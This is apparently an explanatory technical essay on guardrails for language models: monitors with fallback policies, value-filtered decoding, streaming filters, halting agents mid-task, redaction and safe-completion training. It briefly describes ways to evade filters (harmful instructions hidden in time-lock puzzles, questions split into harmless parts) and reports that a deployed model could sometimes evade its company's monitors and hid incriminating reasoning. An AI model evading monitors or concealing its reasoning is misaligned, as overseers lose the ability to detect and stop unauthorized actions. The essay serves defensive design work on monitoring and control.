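
The plus signs mark the situation after the action. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest score, $\pi_{\text{safe}}(z) = \arg\max_a Q(z,a)$. The intervention rule chooses between the agent and the fallback:

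$$\phi(z,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q(z,a) > 0 \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the user has \$2,000, needs \$1,500 to live on and expects no income this month. The agent proposes a \$300 purchase that also commits the user to a \$300 fee next week, with no way to cancel. After the purchase, the margin is \$200. After the fee, it is minus \$100 whatever the agent does, so $Q$ is minus \$100 and the fallback policy takes over, perhaps by choosing a product without the fee. A monitor that checked only the next step would approve the purchase and flag the problem only when the fee came due, too late for any fallback to help. This is why Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback policy together.

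In their terms, an ordinary filter that flags and blocks also has a fallback policy, which is to stop every time, even where stopping is not a safe state.

The formulas describe an ideal that a trained system only approximates. The monitor averages over possible outcomes, so if an action has a 90% chance of a margin of 10 and a 10% chance of minus 20, the average is plus 7 and the monitor allows the action. Training can also make the monitor too optimistic. In the driving test, it recognized only 56% of the actions that its fallback failed to recover from. The method also needs a simulator that reports what each action leads to, which is easier to build for a shopping cart than for a paragraph's effect on its reader.

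Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use a related tool from control theory without switching policies. They train a function $b(h)$ that is positive when the model's hidden state $h$, its activations at a given token, resembles those of safe responses. At each token where the state falls outside this learned safe region, the method looks for the change $u$ closest to the one the model was about to make, subject to

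$$\nabla b(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Because $b(h_t)$ is negative there, the condition requires a change that raises it. Since the method can push the hidden state in any direction, a suitable correction is nearly always available. That doesn't mean a safe continuation exists, because the correction leaves the words already on the screen untouched. Tran and colleagues also make their guarantees conditional on the learned function capturing the intended notion of safety.

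### Filtering tokens by how the response will probably end

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, work with likelihood instead of existence. Their method computes $V$ for each candidate next token, as the probability that the model would finish safely after that token, and permits only tokens whose value reaches a threshold $c$:

$$\pi_c(y_t) = \frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t \ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

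The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the others. $Z_c$ is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The ratios between the permitted tokens' probabilities stay the same.

If the values are exact and the filter always permits some token, the finished response is safe with probability at least $c$. This is because a prefix's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is at least $c$, removing the tokens with values below $c$ cannot lower it.

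The method also limits the damage to responses that needed no help. Let $p(X)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $X$ safely without the filter. Then the share of safe responses that the filter disrupts is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)}\;\middle|\;\text{the response is safe}\right]$$

The average runs over safe responses only, so prompts count in proportion to how often the model answers them safely, and the expectation reduces to the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones. To see why the bound holds, we can sample many unfiltered responses and mark each one at the first point where its value falls below 0.9. By the definition of the value, more than 10% of the marked responses end unsafely, so there are fewer than nine safe marked responses for every unsafe one. If the model produces 10 unsafe responses in 1,000, the filter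 disrupts fewer than 90 of the 990 safe ones, or about 9%.

Einbinder and colleagues prove the bound separately for each prompt. They track the probability of the text so far among responses that end unsafely, divided by its probability among those that end safely. This ratio starts at 1, and across safe responses its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a safe response's ratio ever reaches $\lambda$ is therefore at most $1/\lambda$.

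The bound is informative only if the model's overall rate of safe responses is higher than the threshold $c$. For a model that answers safely 86% of the time and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about 147%, which imposes no limit. Strict thresholds therefore give a useful guarantee only for models that are already quite safe.

### Both methods at a threshold of 0.9

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The response begins "You could", and there are three candidates for the next word. The table shows each word's value and its probability with and without the filter. The last column shows an older approach that Einbinder and colleagues compare with their own. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ and rescales, here with $\lambda = 2$.

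| Next word | Value | Model alone | Filter at 0.9 | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | 0.99 | 90% | 100% | 96.2% |
| spray | 0.6 | 6% | 0% | 2.9% |
| burn | 0.2 | 4% | 0% | 0.9% |

The filter leaves only "call". Reweighting makes "burn" rarer, but "burn" still appears about once in 110 responses. Reweighting also shifts the probabilities even when every candidate is harmless.

A few words later, the text reads "You could call a pest controller, or pour". The candidates are now "boiling", which scores 0.4, and "bleach" and "petrol", which score lower. The filter allows none of them, so $Z_c$ is zero and $\pi_c$ is undefined.

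With exact values, this dead end could not have happened. "Pour" passed the filter, so its estimated value was at least 0.9. The value of a prefix is the average over its next words, so at least one of those words must have a value at least as high. A dead end in the middle of a response therefore means that at least one estimate was wrong, or that the system looked at only a sample of the vocabulary and missed the words that would have passed. In the published algorithm, the system draws up to 40 candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest score. Here it would write "boiling", although the estimate gives the response a 60% chance of ending badly, and the user would see no sign of a problem.

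The sentence still has a safe continuation, such as "yourself a drink and leave the nest alone until winter, when the colony dies." If the model samples "yourself" once in 10,000 times, 40 draws will include it about 0.4% of the time.

The control-theoretic guardrail would treat the same text differently because its value depends on the best available policy rather than on what the model usually does. It might allow "spray" at the first step, since a careful policy could still continue with advice to leave the spraying to a professional. A designer could make the guardrail as strict as the token filter by subtracting 0.9 from the score and using the result as the monitor. "Call" would then pass at plus 0.09, and proposing "spray" would trigger the fallback policy at minus 0.3.

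After "pour", that monitor rejects every candidate, and the fallback policy generates the next action, which in this method can be a whole sentence. The policy may produce the harmless ending, or it may refuse if the designer has included refusals among its actions. The formula returns the highest-scoring action even if every action scores below zero.

Neither method halts unless the designer adds halting as an option. In an output filter, halting fits naturally in the last branch of the token algorithm. When no candidate passes, the system can check whether the text already released is acceptable and, if so, end the response there with a short notice. It should also log each time no candidate passes, because frequent occurrences point to a bad threshold or estimate.

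### What an estimated value can and can't guarantee

In practice, a small neural network estimates the value from the model's hidden states and, like Anthropic's probe, is trained on labels for whole responses. Cunningham and colleagues weighted their training to keep the probe from scoring a harmless opening near 0.5, but 0.5 is the correct value estimate if half the responses with that opening end badly. A probe that detects harmful content and one that predicts endings should give such an opening different scores, so a designer can't simply reuse one as the other.

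Errors in the estimate invalidate the bound, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They collect responses that ended safely and record the lowest estimated value each one reached. With 999 responses and a target of 5%, they pick the highest threshold that has at most 49 of the recorded values below it. The filter then disrupts at most 5% of safe responses on average, however poor the estimate. A poor estimate lowers the threshold, so the filter catches fewer unsafe responses. The guarantee requires new safe responses to be statistically similar to the collected ones, which may stop being true when the application gets a new kind of user. It doesn't cover how many unsafe responses the filter prevents.

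In tests on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, a judge rated 84% of the unfiltered responses harmless. With a 5% target for disrupted safe responses, the figure was 83%, so the filter made no measurable improvement. With a 45% target, it rose to 93.5%. That cut unsafe responses by more than half, but it meant accepting disruption to nearly half of the safe ones. The right target depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

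The judge was a language model that had also labelled the training data, so the figures may partly reflect how well the filter learned to match this judge. On a balanced sample, the researchers agreed with the judge in 256 of 280 cases.

Dead ends were uncommon at moderate settings. On three datasets, the algorithm resorted to its best-scoring candidate less than 10% of the time, except on HH-RLHF with a target of 85%, where it did so about 70% of the time. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 didn't reduce that figure, so the cause was probably a threshold that the estimates seldom reached rather than bad luck in the draws.

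An intervention can also make a good response worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested reading about their history. With the filter, the response opened with the same words but then began to describe how the device is made. The theorem that filtering improves safety applies to averages and exact values, so it doesn't rule out such cases.

### Limits that no better classifier can remove

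Both the prefix test and the value estimate assume that someone can tell acceptable text from unacceptable text. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that no efficient filter can do this in some settings. Their proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can create these cryptographic puzzles quickly, but nobody can solve them without a set amount of computation, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist but have not proved it.

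For prompt filters, the theorem proves that some model and some source of harmful prompts defeat every filter much faster than the model. Each prompt hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle disguised as ordinary text. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a benign one. The difference in speed is realistic, since operators choose small filters to save time and money. The theorem's model is artificial, because its designer built it to look for puzzles. The reconstruction attacks in Anthropic's trials exploited a similar gap without cryptography.

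The theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect, since it holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. For any model and prompt, Ball and colleagues show how to build a second model, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answer to that prompt. The theorem needs the further assumption that harm becomes apparent only after the user or events in the world carry out a computation far too large for the filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem is no argument against a filter that looks for plainly written weapon instructions. It is more relevant to answers such as long business plans or large programs, whose consequences may take months to appear.

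If a filter can always stop, a safe continuation exists unless the prefix is already unacceptable. The output theorem shows that it can be impossible to determine whether a prefix is unacceptable. The power to halt is then of little use, because the filter cannot tell when to halt and would have to halt every output to be safe.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe and that an auditor needs access to its weights. Their theorems support the first claim in the worst case. The proofs concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out a probe on its activations, but they also don't show that such a probe would succeed.

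They also describe earlier work by Glukhov and others, who reached a similar result by different arguments. One is that the harmfulness of a text can be undecidable, meaning that no program can judge it correctly in every case. In another, the model encrypts its answer with a key that it shares with the user, an arrangement that time-lock puzzles make unnecessary. Glukhov and others also point out that a user can split a forbidden question into harmless parts and combine the answers. A filter that judges each response separately will apply its policy correctly and still pass every part. Schneider's framework already predicts this failure, because no single sequence that the monitor watches contains the violation.

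The last theorem concerns filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. It relies on watermarks, which are signals hidden in a text's choice of words. If a watermark can survive a given class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to get a harmful instruction past any efficient filter restricted to those edits. Light paraphrasing might therefore leave the instruction intact. Discarding the prompt and sending a fixed refusal would remove the instruction, but a filter that can't tell the attacker's prompts from benign ones would have to refuse both.

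## Stopping a response part-way through

A halt is the simplest way to act on a flag, because nobody has to write anything new. The application still has to deal with the text it has already sent, the conversation that produced it and any task the model was carrying out. A complete halt takes five steps:

1. Check text before it reaches the user if the application can tolerate the delay, and check every tool call before it runs.
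2. After a flag, stop the model and drop everything that has not yet reached the user, including text already waiting in a queue.
3. Send a stop signal that a program can read, and show the user a short notice.
4. Treat the partial text as incomplete. Don't save it as an answer or let a program act on it.
5. Before the next turn, take the flagged exchange out of the conversation that the model receives.

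How much there is to clean up depends mainly on whether the filter checks text before or after the user sees it.

### Three times to check

A filter that waits for the finished response has the most context, but the user sees nothing until the check is complete. F5, a network security company, documents a product that works this way. Even if an application requests a stream, the product collects the whole response, checks it and returns it in one piece.

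Buffered checking releases the response in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes how Azure's filter does this by default. The service collects some text, runs the filter on it and either releases or blocks the chunk, repeating this until the response ends. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same method in Amazon's cloud service under the name "synchronous mode".

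With asynchronous checking, the service sends each piece of text immediately and runs the filter in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream, but the user has already received some or all of the offending text. In an October 2024 copy of *Content filtering*, Microsoft guaranteed the stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. An April 2026 copy of *Content streaming* repeats the guarantee.

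English text averages about four characters per token, so 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens. A model that generates 50 tokens a second produces them in five seconds. In that time, someone reading four words a second would read about 20 of the roughly 175 words. A program that records the stream gets all 175, which is enough for a short recipe or several steps of a procedure. The guarantee also covers only violations that the filter catches.

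The table compares the three timings for a 500-token answer at that speed. It assumes that each check takes 0.2 seconds and the buffered system uses 50-token chunks.

| When the filter checks | First text appears after | Unchecked text the user may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Finished response | 10.2 seconds | none |
| Buffered chunks | 1.2 seconds | none |
| In parallel with display | almost no delay | up to about 250 tokens |

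After the first chunk, the buffered system can show a new one every second, because the model writes the next chunk while the filter checks the previous one. The user therefore waits about an extra second at the start, and for most public applications the added safety is worth the delay. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants that can remove text after displaying it.

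Asynchronous checking also limits what a filter can do after it flags text. AWS warns that its asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as personal data. The user may already have received it.

Buffering can miss a pattern that is split between two chunks. If one chunk ends with the first eight digits of a credit card number and the next begins with the other eight, a filter that checks each chunk separately may recognize neither half. Checking each new chunk together with the earlier text lets the filter recognize the number, but the first eight digits are already on the screen. If the pattern has a fixed length, the system can prevent this by holding back that many characters from the end of each chunk, which is 19 for a card number with spaces.

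An application can also buffer only the risky parts of a response. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for the Drupal website software, describes a system that streams text until it matches a start pattern. The system then holds the text until a stop pattern appears or the response ends, and the filter releases, suppresses or rewrites it. For the novelist's writing assistant, the start pattern could be the formatting mark that opens a block of code. The prose would stream at full speed, and the attack code would never appear. This works well for content with a recognizable beginning, but an attack described in dialogue would not trigger the buffer.

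### Reading an asynchronous signal correctly

With asynchronous checking, filter results arrive in separate messages that refer to text already sent. Microsoft's messages include three character positions, counted from the start of the prompt. A result applies to the text between `start_offset` and `end_offset`, and the filter has fully checked the text up to `check_offset`.

In an example that Microsoft publishes, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them. The service first reports that characters 65 to 1,056 are safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message flags the same range as protected material and stops the stream. By then nearly 1,000 characters have gone out, which is almost the whole window.

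A program that treated the first message as clearance would have been wrong, because another classifier had not yet returned a result. `check_offset` was still 65 in both messages, so the program should treat text as cleared only up to that position.

In another of Microsoft's examples, the answer passes the filter, and the `finish_reason` "stop" arrives before the last filter results. A program that closes the connection on receiving "stop" would miss a violation in the last few sentences, so programs have to keep reading until the marker that ends the stream.

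### How much unsafe text gets through

Detection lag has several sources, and a designer can estimate their combined effect. Suppose the classifier needs $d$ tokens of unsafe text before its score crosses the threshold. The model generates $r$ tokens a second, and the check and the stop signal together take $t$ seconds. If the application always displays text $b$ tokens behind the model, the user sees about

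$$E = \max(0,\; d + rt - b)$$

tokens of unsafe text.

With $d = 30$, $r = 50$, $t = 0.4$ and no display delay, the user sees 50 unsafe tokens. A delay of 50 tokens, or one second, reduces this to zero. If the operator switches to a model twice as fast, $rt$ doubles to 40 and the user sees 20 unsafe tokens despite the 50-token delay. Operators should therefore measure the lag again whenever they change the model, even if they do not change the filter.

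A system that waits for a verdict on each chunk doesn't have the $rt$ term, since it sends no text while the check is running, but it still has $d$. If a dangerous procedure builds up over four chunks, the filter may pass the first three and flag only the last. Buffering guarantees that the filter checks all text before the user sees it, but that check may happen too early to recognize the harm.

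Text can also reach the user after the filter flags a response. The implementation error in Anthropic's first trials, for example, would add up to 128 tokens to $E$. A test of a halt should therefore count the tokens that reach the user's device, because a log entry showing that the filter fired doesn't give that number.

### How early a classifier can tell

Reducing $d$ requires a classifier that judges unfinished text well. Most moderation classifiers learn from complete responses, and Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), measured how well such a classifier judges prefixes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, on complete responses and graded it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. The F1 score for harmful responses combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall,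 the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. The classifier's macro F1 was 92.75% on complete responses but fell to 78.60% when it judged each response as it grew, mainly because it flagged more than a third of the benign responses.

The team's Streaming Content Monitor learns from labels on individual tokens. To get these labels with little effort, the researchers had a language model mark the harmful sentences in about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. During training, a second component classifies the whole response, and training penalizes the monitor if that component classifies a response as harmful but no single token scores as harmful. In use, only the token scorer runs, and it stops the response after $k$ tokens have crossed the threshold.

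With $k = 4$, the 7-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.45% and the smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 95.64%. On average it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The best classifier that read complete responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 98.19%, so deciding early reduced accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's and Google's moderation services scored about 76%, but the comparison is unfair because they weren't trained on this dataset.

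Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. A higher $k$ also increases the lag, since at $k = 10$ ten harmful words have to appear before the monitor acts.

The harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 415 words, so the 18% figure corresponds to around 75 words. Without a buffer, the user would already have read or recorded them. Almost 99% of the harmful responses answered harmful prompts. Once a model has started to comply with such a prompt, the rest of the response is fairly predictable, so the monitor probably learned in part to tell compliance from refusal. The dataset contains few examples of a harder case, in which the answer to an innocent question turns dangerous in its last paragraph.

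The monitor also did much worse on data collected by others. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, the largest version had a macro F1 of 70.08%. It caught 43% of the harmful responses, and fewer than half of its flags were correct, though it still beat two older classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling rule may miss subtler kinds of harm. An operator would need to retrain the monitor on examples from its own service before relying on it.

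A newer guard, *SentGuard*, checks whole sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token carries too little meaning for a stable decision. Their system holds back each sentence and checks it, along with everything before it, while the model writes the next. Across five benchmarks, it detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. On one of these benchmarks, WildGuardTest, it detected 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for the token-level guard Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the two had similar false positive rates.

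SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. A streaming filter checks the same response many times, and one false flag is enough to stop it. If a filter had an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly flagging each sentence, it would stop nearly 8% of safe 20-sentence answers. The false positive rate per check therefore understates how often users will lose an answer.

Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the response, so their measure doesn't show how much unsafe text came before the flag. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured this more directly. Their guard estimates how harmful the response is likely to become, the reverse of the value used in the earlier token-filtering method. To train it, they sampled 16 continuations of each chosen prefix and averaged a safety model's scores for them. On 813 unsafe responses, the guard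 stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

With asynchronous display, a response that stops by the end of an unsafe sentence could count as stopped on time even though the user has already seen the whole sentence. A one-sentence buffer like SentGuard's would hide that sentence, so the two designs could work well together. In 91% of the test cases, the harm began in the first sentence, so this benchmark also provides little evidence about responses that become harmful later.

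### What to do with the partial text

Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial output after a mid-response halt as incomplete and to discard it. This is clearly right for text that another program will use. A truncated computer program may still run but lack the line that checks a password, and a truncated contract may lack the clause that limits a payment. The application should wait for a normal stop reason before it saves, parses or executes anything.

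Discarding all of a response can be wasteful when a person will read it. The novelist whose scene broke off at the attack code has two good paragraphs that violate no policy. An application could keep those paragraphs if the filter has cleared them and the reader sees a notice that the scene is unfinished. This is reasonable for fiction, but not for medical or electrical instructions, because the missing part may include a safety warning.

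Microsoft describes its character positions as low-granularity, so a program can't rely on them to cut out only the offending passage. In the "Hey Jude" example, the flagged range covers the whole answer so far. To preserve good paragraphs, an application needs its own record of which chunks passed.

Even when the text is discarded, Anthropic bills for the input and the output it streamed before the halt, and Microsoft bills for the prompt and the tokens the model generated before filtering.

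### Deleting text the user has already read

Microsoft recommends that applications remove flagged text from the screen if it was displayed before the filter flagged it. This helps someone who came across the content by accident, such as a child who would otherwise see a violent passage every time they opened the conversation. It does almost nothing against a person who wanted the content, because they can record the stream with a few lines of code or take a screenshot.

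The developer also has to delete every copy. A chat application may have put the first sentence in a phone notification, read it aloud to a blind user, synchronized it to another device or used it to name the conversation. The developer can remove some of these copies, but a user who had the sentence read aloud has already heard it.

Text that disappears without explanation confuses users and may lead them to ask the same question again. The application should replace it with a notice such as "This answer was removed because it may contain unsafe instructions." If the deleted text included advice that the user may already be following, the application should also warn them not to rely on it. The operator may need to keep a restricted copy of the deleted text, separate from the conversation history, to investigate errors and attacks.

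An operator can choose between the modes by asking whether it would be acceptable for a user to read the worst 1,000 characters that the filter is meant to catch. If so, deleting the text afterwards is good enough. This is true of mild profanity but not of instructions for making a nerve agent, so a service that might produce such instructions should buffer its output.

### Starting the next turn

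A language model has no memory of a conversation between calls, so the application usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. If those messages still include the flagged exchange, the filter and the model will both process it again.

Anthropic requires developers to reset the conversation after a classifier halts a response. They can remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the halt, or clear the history. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, the refusals will continue. This is probably because the classifier scores each response in context, and the context still contains the dangerous request. A user who asks about attack code and then about the weather could be refused both times.

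Leaving the partial answer in the conversation history is also a security problem. If the history contains three steps of a dangerous procedure, the model is more likely to write a fourth. An attacker can try to resume the response by typing "go on", which is a request for dangerous content only when read with the history.

How often old text triggers the filter again depends on the service. Microsoft's October 2024 documentation describes checking the latest user message for harmful content. A dangerous request further back might then escape the prompt check, so the conversation could continue without an error. The model would still receive the old request, so removing it is just as important.

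Anthropic's sample code clears the whole conversation. This is safe but crude, since a user 30 messages into planning a holiday would lose everything because of one flagged reply. A gentler method is to remove only the last user message and the partial answer, and tell the user that the application has done so. If the next response is also flagged, the application can remove earlier messages too. Clearing everything is better when a dangerous request builds up over several harmless-looking messages, because removing the last one leaves most of the request in place.

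The application should also remove the flagged text from any summary or long-term memory it has made from the conversation. Otherwise the text can return in a later session, and the developer will struggle to work out why a new conversation keeps stopping.

### Halting an agent between two actions

A halt doesn't reverse what an agent has already done with its tools. An application can hide text after showing it, but may be unable to recover a payment. It should therefore check each tool call before running it, even if it streams prose before the filter has checked it. It also shouldn't run a tool call from a response that ended in a halt, because the call may be incomplete or part of what the filter flagged.

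OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use in external deployment and requires significant computing power.

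What happens next depends on the product. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In a developer's own program that uses the API, the task stops. For a false alarm, pausing for human review is usually better than stopping the task, and OpenAI expects some false alarms, including in long, legitimate tasks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention undoing work the agent has already done for API users, so developers should plan to undo it themselves.

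Content filters sometimes interrupt agents late in a task. On Microsoft's *content filter* forum page, a developer described a research agent that worked for some time, connected to a company's data and began to use its tools before the filter ended its run as "incomplete". Searching doesn't change the data, so the developer lost only the agent's work. An agent that writes to the same data could have left it inconsistent.

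Developers can often make a halt much less harmful by ordering an agent's steps so that each intermediate state is tolerable. Suppose an agent has to move 40 conference guests from one hotel to another. If it cancels a guest's old room before booking the new one, a halt between the two calls leaves that guest without a room. If it books the new room first, a halt leaves the guest with two rooms, which costs some money, but they still have somewhere to stay.

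The agent can stop safely between one guest's move and the next. If the filter flagged something other than the current step, the agent can finish the current guest's move before stopping. If the flagged action is itself the next step, the agent must stop immediately, because a rule that let it finish whatever it had started would also let it finish an attack.

To stop part-way through a move, the program needs a checkpoint, a saved record of what it has done and what remains. It records what it is about to do before each call and the result afterwards. If it halts at guest 16, the record might show that 15 moves are complete and that guest 16 has a new room but the old one has not been cancelled. The program can then either cancel the old room or undo the new booking.

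A call in progress when the halt occurs is harder to deal with. The program may have sent the booking request but not received a reply, leaving it with no record of whether the room was booked. It should check the hotel's system before trying again. Many booking and payment systems accept a unique reference with each request and ignore repeats with the same reference, which makes a second attempt safe.

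Ordinary code, not the agent, should carry out the undo steps. If the monitor stopped the agent for unauthorized behavior, asking the agent to clean up would give it access to its tools again. The clean-up code needs permission only for the specific reversals it performs, and it should leave the logs intact so that investigators can see what happened.

The halt also has to reach everything the agent started. Anthropic notes that a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent uses subagents, which are model calls that handle parts of the task. If the main agent stops but a subagent keeps booking rooms, the task is still running. Withdrawing their shared credentials stops them more dependably than sending each one a message, but it also blocks the clean-up code unless that code has its own credentials.

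In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Anthropic tells developers to check two fields for the refusal, because one of them may show a normal ending. Work the agent did outside the session stays as it was.

Resetting the conversation creates a further risk for agents. If the program deletes the last few turns, the agent may lose its only record of having booked 16 rooms, and book them again when it restarts. The program therefore has to store the checkpoint outside the conversation. It can then use the checkpoint to open the new conversation with a short summary of the current state that leaves out the flagged text.

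Early detection matters more for agents because some actions can't be undone. The program can cancel a hotel room, for example, but it can't unsend an email to 40 guests. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A monitor that relies on that reasoning may therefore flag a problem several actions late, or not at all. The program should hold actions it can't undo until the end of the task and require a fresh check, or a person's approval, before each one.

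## Refusing, redacting or rewriting the response

If the application is still holding back the flagged text, the system can remove the offending span, answer only the safe part of the question, have a model write a new response, or refuse, instead of simply halting. Redaction keeps nearly all of the original answer, but refusing, which keeps none of it, is sometimes better because an answer with parts missing can mislead someone who would have managed without one.

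### Redacting a span

To redact text, a system has to know where the offending part begins and ends. Many classifiers give one score for everything written so far, which doesn't show where to cut. Redaction therefore works best on material with a recognizable form, such as card numbers and email addresses. It also suits answers that make sense without the missing part, such as a summary of a customer's complaint with the customer's phone number removed.

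The reader may still be able to work out what the filter removed. Suppose an assistant summarizes a payroll file and the filter hides one salary: "The three designers earn \$190,000 in total. Anna earns \$60,000, Ben earns \$70,000 and Carla earns (removed)." The reader can subtract to find that Carla earns \$60,000. Similarly, hiding a name does little to conceal someone's identity if the next sentence describes them as the village's only dentist. Instructions are even harder to redact, because a knowledgeable reader can often infer a missing quantity from the surrounding steps. A designer can test for this by asking a language model to fill in the gaps. If the model often succeeds, some readers will too, and the filter has to remove more or respond in another way.

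A user can also defeat redaction by asking again and combining the answers, for example if the filter hides Carla's salary in one answer and the total in the next. If the operator knows in advance what is secret, keeping it out of the model's input is safer.

Redacting part of a safe answer can make it dangerous. An answer about cleaning a bath might recommend bleach and then warn against mixing it with ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A filter that flags any mention of toxic gas could delete the warning and leave the recommendation. The system should therefore check the redacted answer as a whole before sending it, and mark the gap so that the reader knows something is missing.

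### Answering part of the question

A partial answer covers what the policy allows and leaves out the rest. Someone who asks how burglars get past door locks can learn which locks are weak and what to buy instead, but not how to pick a lock. This requires a model that can apply the policy and determine how much detail is safe. Partial answers suit dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

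Redacted or rewritten responses can include a detail that should have been withheld, or reveal a little more in the answer to each of several follow-up questions. They can also be too vague to help anyone, which is hard for the user to notice if the response doesn't mention that something is missing.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the request, answering fully if it seemed harmless and refusing if it didn't. The paper shows how fragile this approach was by comparing two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model o3 gave detailed figures when the wording sounded like an engineering problem, and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to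 give figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

Safe-completion training focuses on whether the output is safe instead. In the first stage, a model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes a response. It can answer directly, give high-level guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. A judge model filters out unsafe responses, and the model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and responses from the prompt alone.

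The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. One scoring model rates an answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and another rates its safety $s$ on the same scale. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can get a high $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by declining clearly and offering a useful alternative. The table uses invented scores to show how the reward works for a dual-use question.

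| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview without operational detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores rules out severe violations, since a safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness, but it penalizes minor violations less. With these numbers, the answer with the borderline detail gets the highest reward, so training would favor it over the fully compliant overview.

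OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The new rule allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. The model should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information is harmless.

### How safe completions compare with refusals

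Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled pair had the same architecture and differed only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in capability and training data.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on harmless and malicious prompts stayed about the same overall. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that gain may be because it is a better model.

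OpenAI had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

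These ratings are more convincing than the automatic helpfulness scores, which rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts in the controlled pair. That scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that replaces refusals with safety advice will score higher. The automatic scores also exclude unsafe answers. If the grader marks o3's pyrotechnic figures as unsafe, they don't count toward o3's helpfulness average, even if they would have been useful to a licensed technician.

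The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

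### What the training leaves for a filter

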